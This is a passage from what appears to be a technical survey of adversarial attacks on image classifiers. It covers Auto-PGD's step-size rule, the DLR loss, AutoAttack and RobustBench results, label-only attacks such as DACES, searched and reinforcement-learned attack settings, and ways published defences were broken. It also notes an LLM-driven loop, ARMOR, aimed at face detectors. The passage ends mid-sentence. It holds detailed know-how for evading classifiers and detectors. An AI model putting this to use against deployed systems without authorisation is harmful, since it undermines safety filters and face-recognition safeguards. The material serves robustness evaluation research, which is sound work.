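Croce and Hein fault ordinary PGD for using a constant step size, not reacting when the loss stops rising, and proceeding in the same way whether it has 25 steps or 1,000. In their tests, extremely small steps kept the loss from levelling off early but didn't give better results. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, requires the user to set only the number of steps.

Each step has two parts. The attack first takes an ordinary PGD step of size $\eta$ to a provisional picture $u$, and then mixes that move with the previous one:

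$$u^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y))\big),$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(u^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big).$$

The last term is called momentum. Suppose a pixel value started at 120 with a budget of 8, was 122 one step ago and is now 124. If the provisional picture has it at 128, the new value is 124 + 3 + 0.5 = 127.5, where 0.5 is the momentum term.

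The first step size is $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the range in which a pixel value may move. A step that large takes the value to an edge of the range from any starting point, so early steps jump between distant parts of the permitted region. Later, the attack narrows the search by halving the step size $\eta$.

It considers halving only at certain checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps. Each interval after that is shorter than the last by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps the intervals are therefore 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 steps, and the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

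1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

With a budget of 8/255, for example, the attack starts with a step size of 16/255. At step 22, it compares the number of times the loss has risen with a threshold of 0.75 × 22 = 16.5. If the loss has risen 16 times, the step size drops to 8/255. If it has risen 17 times, the step size stays at 16/255 until step 41, where the threshold is 0.75 × 19 = 14.25.

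The second condition catches cycles that the first one misses. If the loss rises slightly on four steps and then falls all the way back on the fifth, it has risen on 80% of the steps with no net gain. Whenever the attack halves the step size, it also returns to the picture with the highest loss so far, because a finer search makes most sense around the best result. The toy rule described earlier also returned to the best picture, but it reacted to every failed step, whereas Auto-PGD allows one step in four to fail.

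Feedback has only a limited effect on the step size here. The rule can halve the step but never enlarge it, and a run of 100 steps includes only seven decisions about whether to halve it, because the checkpoint at step 99 comes too late to affect the run. Every run therefore follows one of 128 possible schedules, which range from a constant step of $2\varepsilon$ to a step that ends at $\varepsilon/64$.

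### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

A defender can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish by multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant. The network gives the same answers, but its probabilities move very close to 0 and 1. No step-size rule can fix this. Croce and Hein showed that, for a published defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better.

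They therefore designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). "Logits" is another name for the scores. Write $g_y$ for the score of the true class and $g_{(1)} \ge g_{(2)} \ge g_{(3)}$ for the three highest scores. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{g_y - \max_{i \ne y} g_i}{g_{(1)} - g_{(3)}}.$$

If the scores are 10, 7 and 2 and the first class is the true one, the loss is −3/8. If a defender multiplies every score by 100, the loss is −300/800, which is still −3/8. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it either. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

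A targeted version, which aims for a particular wrong class $t$, replaces the highest wrong-class score with $g_t$ and, in the denominator, replaces the third-highest score with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. The ordinary version therefore needs at least three classes and the targeted version at least four, so neither applies as written to the two-class face detectors that ARMOR attacks.

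The choice of loss can matter far more than the step size. One network in Croce and Hein's tests classified 93.52% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Using the same feedback rule with both losses, Auto-PGD lowered that accuracy only to 89.48% with cross-entropy but to zero with the targeted DLR loss.

### Four attacks in a fixed order

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change to the picture that produces a wrong answer. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that move the classifier's scores toward a wrong answer.

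| Attack | Effort per picture | Settings during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | one run of 100 steps | step size set by feedback |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | nine runs of 100 steps, each for a different wrong class | step size set by feedback |
| FAB, targeted | nine runs of 100 steps, each for a different wrong class | constants fixed in advance |
| Square Attack | up to 5,000 queries | size of the squares follows a preset schedule |

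Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed on. The attacks exchange no other information, so Lee and colleagues are right that they don't share results. Croce and Hein rely instead on using different kinds of attack. On one defended network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. A controller that could predict which attack would work might save time, but a tester who runs all four and counts any success doesn't need the prediction.

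### How much the feedback contributed

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, with the same settings throughout. In their main comparison of 49 deterministic models, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

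Most of that success probably didn't come from the feedback. Auto-PGD beat the published evaluation on only 21 of the 49 models with cross-entropy and on 45 with the targeted DLR loss, although the targeted version also ran nine times per picture instead of once.

Comparing Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on the same loss, with the same number of steps and restarts, is a better test of the step-size rule. Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, at constant step sizes of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 35 with DLR. This comparison is demanding because the best version of PGD differed from model to model, so a tester would have to run all six to find it.

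Auto-PGD did worse than constant-step PGD mainly on models where the largest constant step, $2\varepsilon$, worked best. Croce and Hein attribute this to defences that make the gradient misleading, so that a big step works as an "informed random search". Auto-PGD's rule can only shrink the step, which is a disadvantage on those models. The complete suite still did better there than any version of PGD, because FAB is less sensitive to misleading gradients.

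However, Auto-PGD's average advantage is small. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the 43 models, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The PGD column shows the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$.

| Loss | PGD, constant step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

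Adjusting the step size gained between 0.8 and 1.9 points over keeping it at a single sensible constant. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR gained more: 4.4 points for PGD and 5.5 for Auto-PGD. All six versions of PGD kept their step size constant, so the gain from adjusting it may come partly from shrinking the step, which a preset decay would also do.

These numbers support the case for simple rules, because a reasonable constant step size comes close to Auto-PGD on average. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that nobody has to choose the step size. On this kind of task, a more intelligent controller of the step size would have only a point or two to gain.

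### RobustBench and current practice

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) based the public leaderboard *RobustBench* on AutoAttack, to compare defended classifiers under identical conditions. They test each submitted model themselves and also record any other attack that gets a lower robust accuracy. These records give a rough idea of how much AutoAttack could be improved. For the three most robust CIFAR-10 models on an early version of the leaderboard, other attacks lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points, in one case from 66.58% to 66.56%. Those attacks combined AutoAttack with another gradient attack, so they may well miss the same adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

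RobustBench also leaves out the hardest cases. It accepts only models that have nonzero gradients, give the same answer each time they see the same picture, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often just make gradient attacks harder, and that testing them requires building a time-consuming attack for each one. The tiny margins at the top of the leaderboard therefore apply to classifiers on which standard attacks can be expected to work.

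Even within the limits, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One defence had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had succeeded on many pictures where the gradient attacks had failed, which is suspicious because Square Attack has less information. They ran it from 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The warning follows a simple numerical rule, but the tester still decides what to do next.

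Many researchers still use AutoAttack. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark for modern networks, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks. Some users cut it down to save computing time. The evaluation in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses 40 steps instead of 100, and covers a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Auto-PGD adjusts to the shorter run by moving its first checkpoint from step 22 to step 9, but the reduced suite may still miss adversarial examples that the full suite would find.

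A defence from 2026 shows a more serious weakness in these attacks. The network in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* starts from a random internal state, so its answers can vary. AutoAttack's version for such models, which averages several gradients (20 here) before each step, left the network with 76.63% robust accuracy. Plain PGD, run for 100 steps against an ordinary ResNet-50 and then transferred, left it with 70.59%, about six points lower, even though AutoAttack had full access to the defended network and PGD didn't use it. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 81.81% on its own, so the usual warning sign of unreliable gradients was absent. The researchers accept that their AutoAttack figure isn't a worst case. The gradients are probably the problem, and if so, a better step-size controller would have followed the same poor directions.

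This network falls outside RobustBench's limits, but similar problems occur more widely. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, classifies reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". One of its examples is TRADES, a well-established way to train robust networks, which can produce misleading gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

Another objection, from *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), is that AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 alters pictures so strongly that even simple detection programs catch nearly all of them. Auto-PGD raises the loss without taking detection into account. To get pictures that are harder to detect, someone has to add that goal to the objective, much as ARMOR adds a floor on SSIM, because a feedback rule for the step size can't change the objective.

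### Feedback from right and wrong answers alone

Auto-PGD measures the loss at every step, but a numerical rule can work with much less information. A label-only attack receives only the target's predicted label for each query, which doesn't show whether a failed attempt was close. A rule can still use the number of recent attempts that succeeded.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack. The attack starts with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. Each move consists of a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, followed by a small inward step that reduces it.

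The sideways step should succeed about half the time, because close to a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, half of all random directions lead to the wrong-answer side. If far fewer than half succeed, the boundary must be curving noticeably over the length of the step, and the attack shortens the step. If the success rate is close to half or higher, the attack lengthens the step. The attack adjusts the inward step in the same way, using that step's own success rate. The attack has converged when the inward step has shrunk close to zero.

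This was enough to make the attack competitive with those that use gradients. On ResNet-50, the median squared size of the change was less than half that of the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings and about a third larger than that of DeepFool, another gradient attack.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, put the feedback into a single formula. Their Evolutionary attack adds random noise to the current picture and also pulls it towards the original by a fraction $\mu$ of the remaining distance. Without the pull, almost no random move in so many dimensions would bring the picture closer. If $\mu$ is too large, the classifier recovers the right answer and the attempt fails. If it is too small, most attempts succeed but make little progress. The attack therefore aims for a success rate of one in five:

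$$\mu \leftarrow \mu \cdot \exp\big(P_{\text{success}} - \tfrac{1}{5}\big).$$

In the original program, $P_{\text{success}}$ covers the last 30 attempts. If 15 of them succeeded, $\mu$ grows by 35%. If six succeeded, $\mu$ stays the same, and if none did, it shrinks by 18%. The target of one success in five comes from a traditional rule in evolution strategies, a family of optimisers that improve a solution by random variation and selection.

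With 5,000 queries per picture, Dong and colleagues' attack fooled face-recognition networks using changes about 30 times smaller, in mean squared error, than those of the next-best attack. Not all of this improvement comes from the formula for $\mu$, because the attack also learns which pixels are worth changing and searches at a lower resolution. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of those parts, but they didn't test the attack with $\mu$ held constant.

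*Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) points out that attacks in this family differ mainly in how they generate the next attempt. The attacks' rules for adjusting the step size are similar. When Fu and colleagues had a computer search for new attacks, they left the step-size rule out of the search and supplied a similar one by hand.

| Attack | What the rule adjusts | Target success rate | When it adjusts |
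|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | sideways and inward steps | about 50% for the sideways step | according to recent attempts |
| Evolutionary | pull towards the original | 20% | every 30 attempts |
| AutoDA (Fu and colleagues) | step size | 25% | after every attempt |

They also report that the Boundary Attack does almost as well with a constant sideways step of a suitable size. Only the inward step needs feedback, because the room for inward moves shrinks as the picture approaches the original. An attack can therefore use feedback to adjust settings that don't need it, and so could a language model that revises nine settings at once.

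### DACES, a recent label-only attack

Duwe, Münz and Hoos took this approach further in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, a 2026 workshop paper. Their attack, DACES, usually draws 23 candidate changes at a time from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the better half. It starts from the original picture, where small changes rarely fool the classifier. While nearly all the candidates fail, the attack multiplies the distribution's spread by a constant factor each round. Once it finds adversarial examples, it returns to the normal update and looks for smaller changes.

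DACES also uses feedback to decide how many queries to make. While the candidates are still far from the boundary, it submits only the one closest to the original and assumes that the others fool the classifier too. When that candidate fails to fool the classifier, the attack submits roughly the best 30%, and when most of that group has crossed the boundary, it submits all the candidates. Submitting fewer candidates early on allows 80% more rounds for the same number of queries.

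Duwe and colleagues compared attacks on 200 pictures per network, with 30,000 queries per picture. The table shows the average number of seconds per attack on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. ImageNet contains large photographs and CIFAR-100 very small ones.

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| DACES | 25.0 | 23.6 |
| CGBA | 75.2 | 23.8 |
| Triangle Attack | 126.0 | 107.6 |
| Evolutionary attack | 300.5 | 169.2 |

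A fifth attack, HopSkipJump, runs on an ordinary processor and took 4,743 seconds per picture, compared with 4,332 for DACES on the same kind of hardware. DACES is much faster than the older Evolutionary attack mainly because it evaluates many candidates at once, which suits a graphics processor, while the Evolutionary attack produces one at a time. Better feedback explains little of the difference.

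DACES had the best average over seven ImageNet networks on a score that combines the size of the change to the image with the number of queries (lower is better). But CGBA, which searches along curved paths near the boundary, did clearly better on ViT, the type of network that ARMOR targets, scoring about 103,000 against 214,000 for DACES. On CIFAR-100, DACES came third in Duwe and colleagues' own results, behind CGBA and HopSkipJump, although they claim it had the best average there too.

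Using several attacks together worked better than using any one alone. If a tester ran all five on each ImageNet picture and kept the smallest successful change, the average size of that change would be 1.44, compared with 2.26 if DACES were left out. As with AutoAttack, this benefit requires running every attack, which takes more queries.

DACES still has settings that its feedback doesn't adjust. Duwe and colleagues used an automatic configuration program to find good values for them before the attacks began.

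## Search and reinforcement learning over attack settings

A researcher can have a program search for good settings instead of writing a feedback rule by hand. Duwe and colleagues did this for DACES. Other groups have used programs to choose much more, including which attacks to run, in what order and with which loss. Most of these searches run once per model, and every image then gets the same settings. A few produce a controller that keeps adjusting the attack as it runs. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024. It hasn't displaced AutoAttack, but it includes some of the best measurements of how much tuning helps.

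### Searching for a chain of attacks

Each attack in AutoAttack works on the original picture. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead runs attacks in a chain, each starting from the picture the previous one produced. Between attacks, the program pulls the picture back inside the overall budget.

For each position in the chain, the search picks one of six attacks or none, one of eight perturbation limits and one of eight step counts. A chain of three positions therefore has $(7 \times 8 \times 8)^3$ possible forms, about 90 million. The search doesn't include the step size because Mao and colleagues adjust it automatically, as in Auto-PGD. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of chains, recombines and mutates them, and favours those that fool a network on many of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures with few gradient computations.

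The best chain against a robustly trained network consisted of three attacks. The first two, of 50 and 25 steps, aimed at several wrong classes, and the third used the Carlini–Wagner loss for 125 steps. All three used the full budget of 8/255, so searching over smaller limits gained nothing. Across seven defended networks, the same chain lowered average robust accuracy to 37.6%, compared with 37.8% for AutoAttack, and used 800 gradient computations per picture instead of 4,850. On two ImageNet networks, the gain over AutoAttack was about two percentage points.

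The search itself took three GPU-days. Mao and colleagues also tried other search methods, which did worse:

| Search method | Robust accuracy | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random chains | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| Genetic algorithm | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

Random search had much less time, so the comparison isn't fair. Still, the best of 100 random chains was weaker than the best single attack in the pool, which left 50.12% accuracy on what appears to be the same network. In a space this large, 100 random tries can do worse than a sensible default. This gives some support to the idea that a language model's background knowledge could help when attempts are few, though a good default would help too.

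### Searching for an attack on one defence

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, searched a wider space. They had noticed that experts who break defences by hand reuse the same techniques, so they collected these techniques into a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A3, which looks for the best combination against a given defence. It chooses among:

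- eight attacks with their settings, such as the number of steps and whether to average gradients over random draws;
- loss functions, aimed at a particular wrong class or at any error, and computed from scores or probabilities;
- changes to the network, which either remove a layer or replace it with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients.

The changes to the network are used only to compute the attack. A picture counts as a success only if it also fools the original network.

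A3 first tries each network change with Auto-PGD and keeps the best. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each for the images that the earlier ones failed on. To choose an attack, it tests 64 candidates on 100 images, using a statistical model of the results so far to propose each new candidate. It tests the best 16 on 200 images, then the best four on 400, and keeps the winner. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 for testing all 64 candidates on 10,000 images.

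Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 defences. A3 was at least three points stronger on ten of them and about equal but often faster on the rest. The table shows robust accuracy for some typical cases.

| Defence | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five robustly trained networks from RobustBench (average) | 59.83% | 59.81% |
| Robust network plus random rotation of the picture | 49.53% | 41.99% |
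| Network plus image compression and a layer that distorts its scores | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Network plus a detector for suspicious pictures | 77.64% | 39.54% |

On the RobustBench networks, nine to thirteen hours of searching per model found no attack stronger than AutoAttack. The large gains came on defences with unusual components, where the choice of loss or network change matters most. For the network in the third row, most of the gain came from removing the layer that distorts the scores.

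The two largest gains in the study also required more computing. Against one defence, A3 lowered robust accuracy only from 64.91% to 63.56% under its normal time limit. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per picture, robust accuracy fell to 17.70%. That attack took 38 hours to run, compared with under three for AutoAttack. Against the detector in the last row, a sequence of eight attacks instead of three lowered robust accuracy to 26.87%.

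On the detector, A3 did better than the defence's own designers, whose best combination of attacks had left 31.6%. It did worse than experts on another defence, reaching 3.07% where Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0% with an attack designed by hand. A3 used a rather weak attack there, which evaded the defence's detector because it didn't make the network overconfident. Yao and colleagues had deliberately included old, weak attacks in the search space to avoid assuming in advance what would work. They accepted that A3 could only combine techniques that somebody had already supplied, and in 2021 they thought that inventing a truly new attack could not be fully automated.

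### Tuning one attack to each model

Another approach is to tune a single attack thoroughly. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) searches for the smallest change to an image that fools the network. It already adjusts the permitted size of the change by a feedback rule like that of Rony and colleagues, but its loss, image-update method and step-size schedule are normally fixed.

In 2023, Floris, Mura and colleagues, in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, made the attack's loss, optimizer and step-size schedule adjustable and searched for the best combination on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. The choice of loss seemed to have a large effect. Averaged over the networks, every combination with a loss based on the gap between the two highest class scores left a robust accuracy of 64% to 68%, while those with cross-entropy left 83% to 96%. The choice of schedule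 rarely changed the average by more than a few percentage points.

A later version of the same method casts doubt on the size of that gap. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) rewrote the attack to use only the gradient's sign, as PGD does, and tuned it on far more pictures. On one network that both studies attacked, cross-entropy with a gradually shrinking step left the network 86% accurate in 2023 but 65.8% accurate in 2024, close to the 65.2% left by the best combination. The poor results for cross-entropy in 2023 therefore probably came partly from how the researchers had built and tuned the attack.

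The 2024 version tunes each of twelve combinations with Bayesian optimisation. The optimiser fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts how well untried settings would work and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries settings that look either promising or poorly explored. The first eight of 32 trials are spread evenly over the range, and the optimiser uses the model to choose the other 24. Each trial is scored by the median size of the change needed to fool the network, so one set of values has to work for all the images.

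Averaged over nine CIFAR-10 networks, the FMN configuration that did best in tuning left a robust accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 68.1% at FMN's default settings. But Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left 65.8% without tuning, so most of the gain only made up for poor defaults. Mura and colleagues also point out that one run of FMN gives robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, while Auto-PGD needs a separate run for each.

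### Learned control during the attack

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses feedback to decide which pictures to keep attacking. Its attack is also abbreviated A3 but is unrelated to the tool by Yao and colleagues. The attack runs many times from different starting points. Before each new run, it ranks the surviving pictures by how close they are to fooling the network and drops those furthest away. It drops 10% before the second run, 20% before the third and eventually 97%, while the number of steps per run rises from 25 to 50.

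Dropping pictures works because the loss roughly predicts which ones will eventually fool the network. Liu and colleagues checked this by attacking five networks for 2,000 steps and tracking the pictures that succeeded. After 100 steps these ranked in about the top 60% by loss, and later in the top 5% or higher. The strategy suits an evaluator who wants as many successes as possible with limited computing, but it's no use to someone who needs one particular picture to succeed, because the attack may give up on it.

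The attack also learns where to start. Each run begins with a few steps that push the network's scores in one direction, chosen at random in the first run. The attack records the directions that led to success and favours similar ones in later runs. On most networks the successful starts lowered the true class's score, as expected, but on some networks with misleading gradients they raised it.

On 47 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the attack always left a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, by about 0.1 points on average. It usually needed about a tenth as many passes through the network. Much of that reduction comes from leaving out Square Attack, which makes thousands of queries. The reduction in gradient computations is closer to fivefold. The step size follows a preset cosine schedule that falls towards zero in each run, so none of the improvement over AutoAttack comes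 from adjusting the step size in response to feedback.

Feedback on a setting within a run is more useful when queries are scarce. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the preset schedule for the squares in Square Attack with a neural network that has two hidden layers of ten units. The network sets the size of the next square based on how far the attack has progressed and how often recent squares have raised the loss. A similar network sets the colour.

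The two controllers learned from attacks on one robust network, using 1,000 images and full access to the network's gradients. They then worked on other networks without access to gradients. When many squares succeed, the size controller shrinks them more slowly, so the attack can get the coarse pattern right before adding detail.

The table shows how far the controllers lowered robust accuracy below the better of two hand-made schedules, averaged over 16 CIFAR-10 networks.

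| Queries per picture | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 |

With enough queries, even a mediocre schedule finds nearly the same adversarial examples. The controllers had trained only on runs of 1,000 queries, which may also limit them at 5,000. Without retraining, they were still 2.3 points ahead of hand-made schedules at 5,000 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Because Yatsura and colleagues compared them with hand-made schedules, some of the gain may come from a better average schedule and not from responding to each picture.

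### A policy that learns from earlier pictures

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a program that chooses actions, by rewarding actions that turn out well. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) used it for a black-box attack that reads the target's output probabilities. At each step, the policy receives the current image, its true label and the target's output for it. The policy then picks five values in the image and changes each by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step uses one query.

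Domico and colleagues gave the policy two alternative goals. For maximum loss, the reward is the drop in the logarithm of the probability $p_y$ that the target gives to the true class:

$$r_t = \ln p_y(x_t) - \ln p_y(x_{t+1}).$$

If that probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the reward is 0.29. The attack undoes any move that doesn't lower the probability. It also keeps the ℓ2 size of the total change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) within a budget of 0.3.

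For minimum norm there is no fixed budget. The reward has a second term that penalises growth in the change $\delta$:

$$r_t = \ln p_y(x_t) - \ln p_y(x_{t+1}) + c\,\big(\|\delta_t\|_2 - \|\delta_{t+1}\|_2\big).$$

On CIFAR-10, Domico and colleagues set $c$ to 0.01. If the same move increased the size of the change by 0.05, the penalty would be 0.0005, far smaller than a reward of 0.29. This may explain why the policy had trouble keeping its changes small.

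Each policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely but limits how much each update can change the policy. Training ran for 1,200 updates against one target, which was a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) or a ViT-B/16. The images came from CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. During training, the average success rate of the maximum-loss attack rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the target, and successful attacks needed up to 17% fewer queries.

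The comparison with the original Square Attack used images that were not in the policies' training data. The table gives success rates and, for the minimum-norm attack, the average size of the change in brackets. The size was always 0.30 for the other two attacks.

| Target | Square Attack | Maximum loss | Minimum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 53% | 59% | 62% (0.35) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 61% | 64% | 55% (0.29) |
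| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 31% | 28% | 17% (0.12) |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 48% | 45% | 53% (0.36) |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 48% | 60% | 65% (0.42) |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 29% | 32% | 18% (0.18) |

Domico and colleagues emphasise a gain of 17 points with 31% fewer queries, which is the minimum-norm result on VGG-16 and SVHN. In that case, the attack made changes 40% larger than Square Attack's. At an equal budget, the gain on the same model and dataset was 12 points, and the average gain over all six cases was three points. The comparison also leaves out the queries used for training. An attacker could avoid most of these by training on a surrogate, but they didn't test how well a policy transfers.

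Like the agents in MAGIC, this policy chooses the pixel changes itself instead of adjusting the settings of an attack. It is relevant here because it carries experience from one picture to the next. After thousands of attacks on the same target, it has learned which kinds of change tend to work. A loop like ARMOR's starts each picture with an empty history, so its language model has general knowledge from training but has to find out again what works on the target. It would be easy to add a record of which settings worked on earlier pictures.

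### Settings for a model and settings for a picture

Some settings, such as the weight $C$ in the Carlini–Wagner attack, have to vary between pictures. FMN doesn't use that weight and instead adjusts the size of the change to the picture with a one-line rule. This leaves mainly the loss, the step size and the distribution of effort to tune.

In two studies, tuning the attack to each network gained little over good defaults. When Mao and colleagues searched for a new attack chain for each network, instead of reusing the one they had found on a single network, robust accuracy fell by only another 0.1 percentage points on average. In Mura and colleagues' search, plain gradient descent with the DLR loss and a cosine schedule was among the top three combinations for all nine CIFAR-10 networks. Using it on all nine would have reduced average robust accuracy to 65.3%, making the attack slightly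 stronger than choosing the combination that appeared best for each network, which gave 65.5%. However, the numerical settings within that combination differed between networks, including a tenfold range in step size, and the experiments don't show how much of the gain depended on these differences.

Mura and colleagues also tried a schedule that cuts the step size for each picture when that picture's loss stops improving. On three networks, this feedback rule and the preset cosine schedule both ranked in the top three, using the same loss and update method. The feedback rule left robust accuracies of 72.4%, 69.3% and 62.4%, compared with 71.7%, 68.8% and 61.8% for the preset schedule. The differences are only five to seven pictures in 1,000, so they are weak evidence that feedback is worse, but there's no sign that it helped. Floris and colleagues had earlier found a similar rule two points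 stronger than a cosine schedule when combined with a different update method, though they used at most 100 pictures.

Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of adjustment in one experiment. They began with PGD, using random starting directions and equal effort for every picture. They then added starting directions learned for the model, and finally dropped the hard pictures. The table gives robust accuracy for four defences.

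| Defence | Random directions | Learned directions | Learned directions, hard pictures dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | 59.74% | 59.65% | 59.51% |
| Self-adaptive training | 53.49% | 53.34% | 53.26% |
| OAAT | 51.13% | 51.09% | 51.00% |
| Feature Scatter | 38.56% | 37.92% | 36.75% |

On the first three defences, each adjustment gained about 0.1 points. On Feature Scatter, whose gradients probably mislead the attack, learning directions for the model gained 0.6 points and shifting effort between images gained 1.2. Both kinds of tuning therefore seem to help more where standard attacks work poorly, as the results of Yao and colleagues also suggest.

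Nearly all these figures come from attacks with direct access to the target, while ARMOR's task depends on transfer. Mao and colleagues ran one transfer experiment, in which three robustly trained networks took turns as surrogate and target. The target's average accuracy was 64.6% under the best single attack, 63.3% under a searched combination of several attacks, and 63.1% under a searched chain. The chains included weak attacks such as FGSM, which transferred better than some stronger ones. The search scored each candidate by its success on the target, so it needed queries, much as ARMOR does. It also chose one chain for all the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing settings for each picture would help an attack to transfer.

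## Attacks designed for a particular defence, and language models that write them

The automatic search by Yao et al. gained most on defences with unusual components, where the gains came from a new loss or a replaced layer. Athalye et al. and Tramèr et al. found the same pattern when they broke published defences one at a time. Language models can now do part of the work of designing an attack for a particular defence, mostly by writing the attack's code before it runs.

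### Why published defences failed

In 2017, hardly any researchers tested a new defence with an attack designed for it. By 2020 nearly all of them did, yet Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they examined. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They stayed as close as they could to plain gradient descent and put most of their effort into the loss function. They also noted which of six lessons each attack illustrated.

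| Lesson | Defences it applied to (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing | 7 |
| Find the few components that matter and target them | 6 |
| Choose an objective that is easier to optimise | 6 |
| Make sure that a higher loss means a better attack | 5 |
| Try other optimisers and settings | 5 |
| Use a strong attack when training on adversarial examples | 3 |

The fourth lesson is the clearest example of a problem that no optimiser can solve. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, and an attack maximises the sum of two margins, each positive when that part of the defence fails. One picture has margins of +10 on the classifier and −2 on the detector, and another has +3 and +1. The attack selects the first picture because its total is 8 rather than 4, but the detector rejects that picture, while the second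 gets past both parts. A better optimiser would only find the wrong picture more reliably. If the attack instead maximises the smaller margin, the first picture scores −2 and the second scores +1, so the attack selects the second.

A controller that can change loss weights can also solve this problem by putting three times the weight on the detector. The totals then become 4 and 6, and the attack again selects the second picture. So tuning an attack is not always clearly distinct from redesigning it, though someone must first have included the detector in the loss.

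Settings also matter on their own. Tramèr and colleagues' fifth lesson covers the number of steps and repetitions, and it is the only lesson they list for one defence, an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another. But it also covers switching to a black-box attack when the loss is hard to differentiate. That is a change of method, so the count of five overstates how often tuning alone was enough.

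### A blocked gradient

The seven defences whose gradients Athalye and colleagues found unusable had a more basic problem. A defence that rounds pixel values shows how it arises. Let $g$ round each value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to the nearest multiple of 8, and let $f$ be an ordinary classifier that receives the rounded picture. The rounding barely alters the picture but may erase an attacker's small changes. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs is

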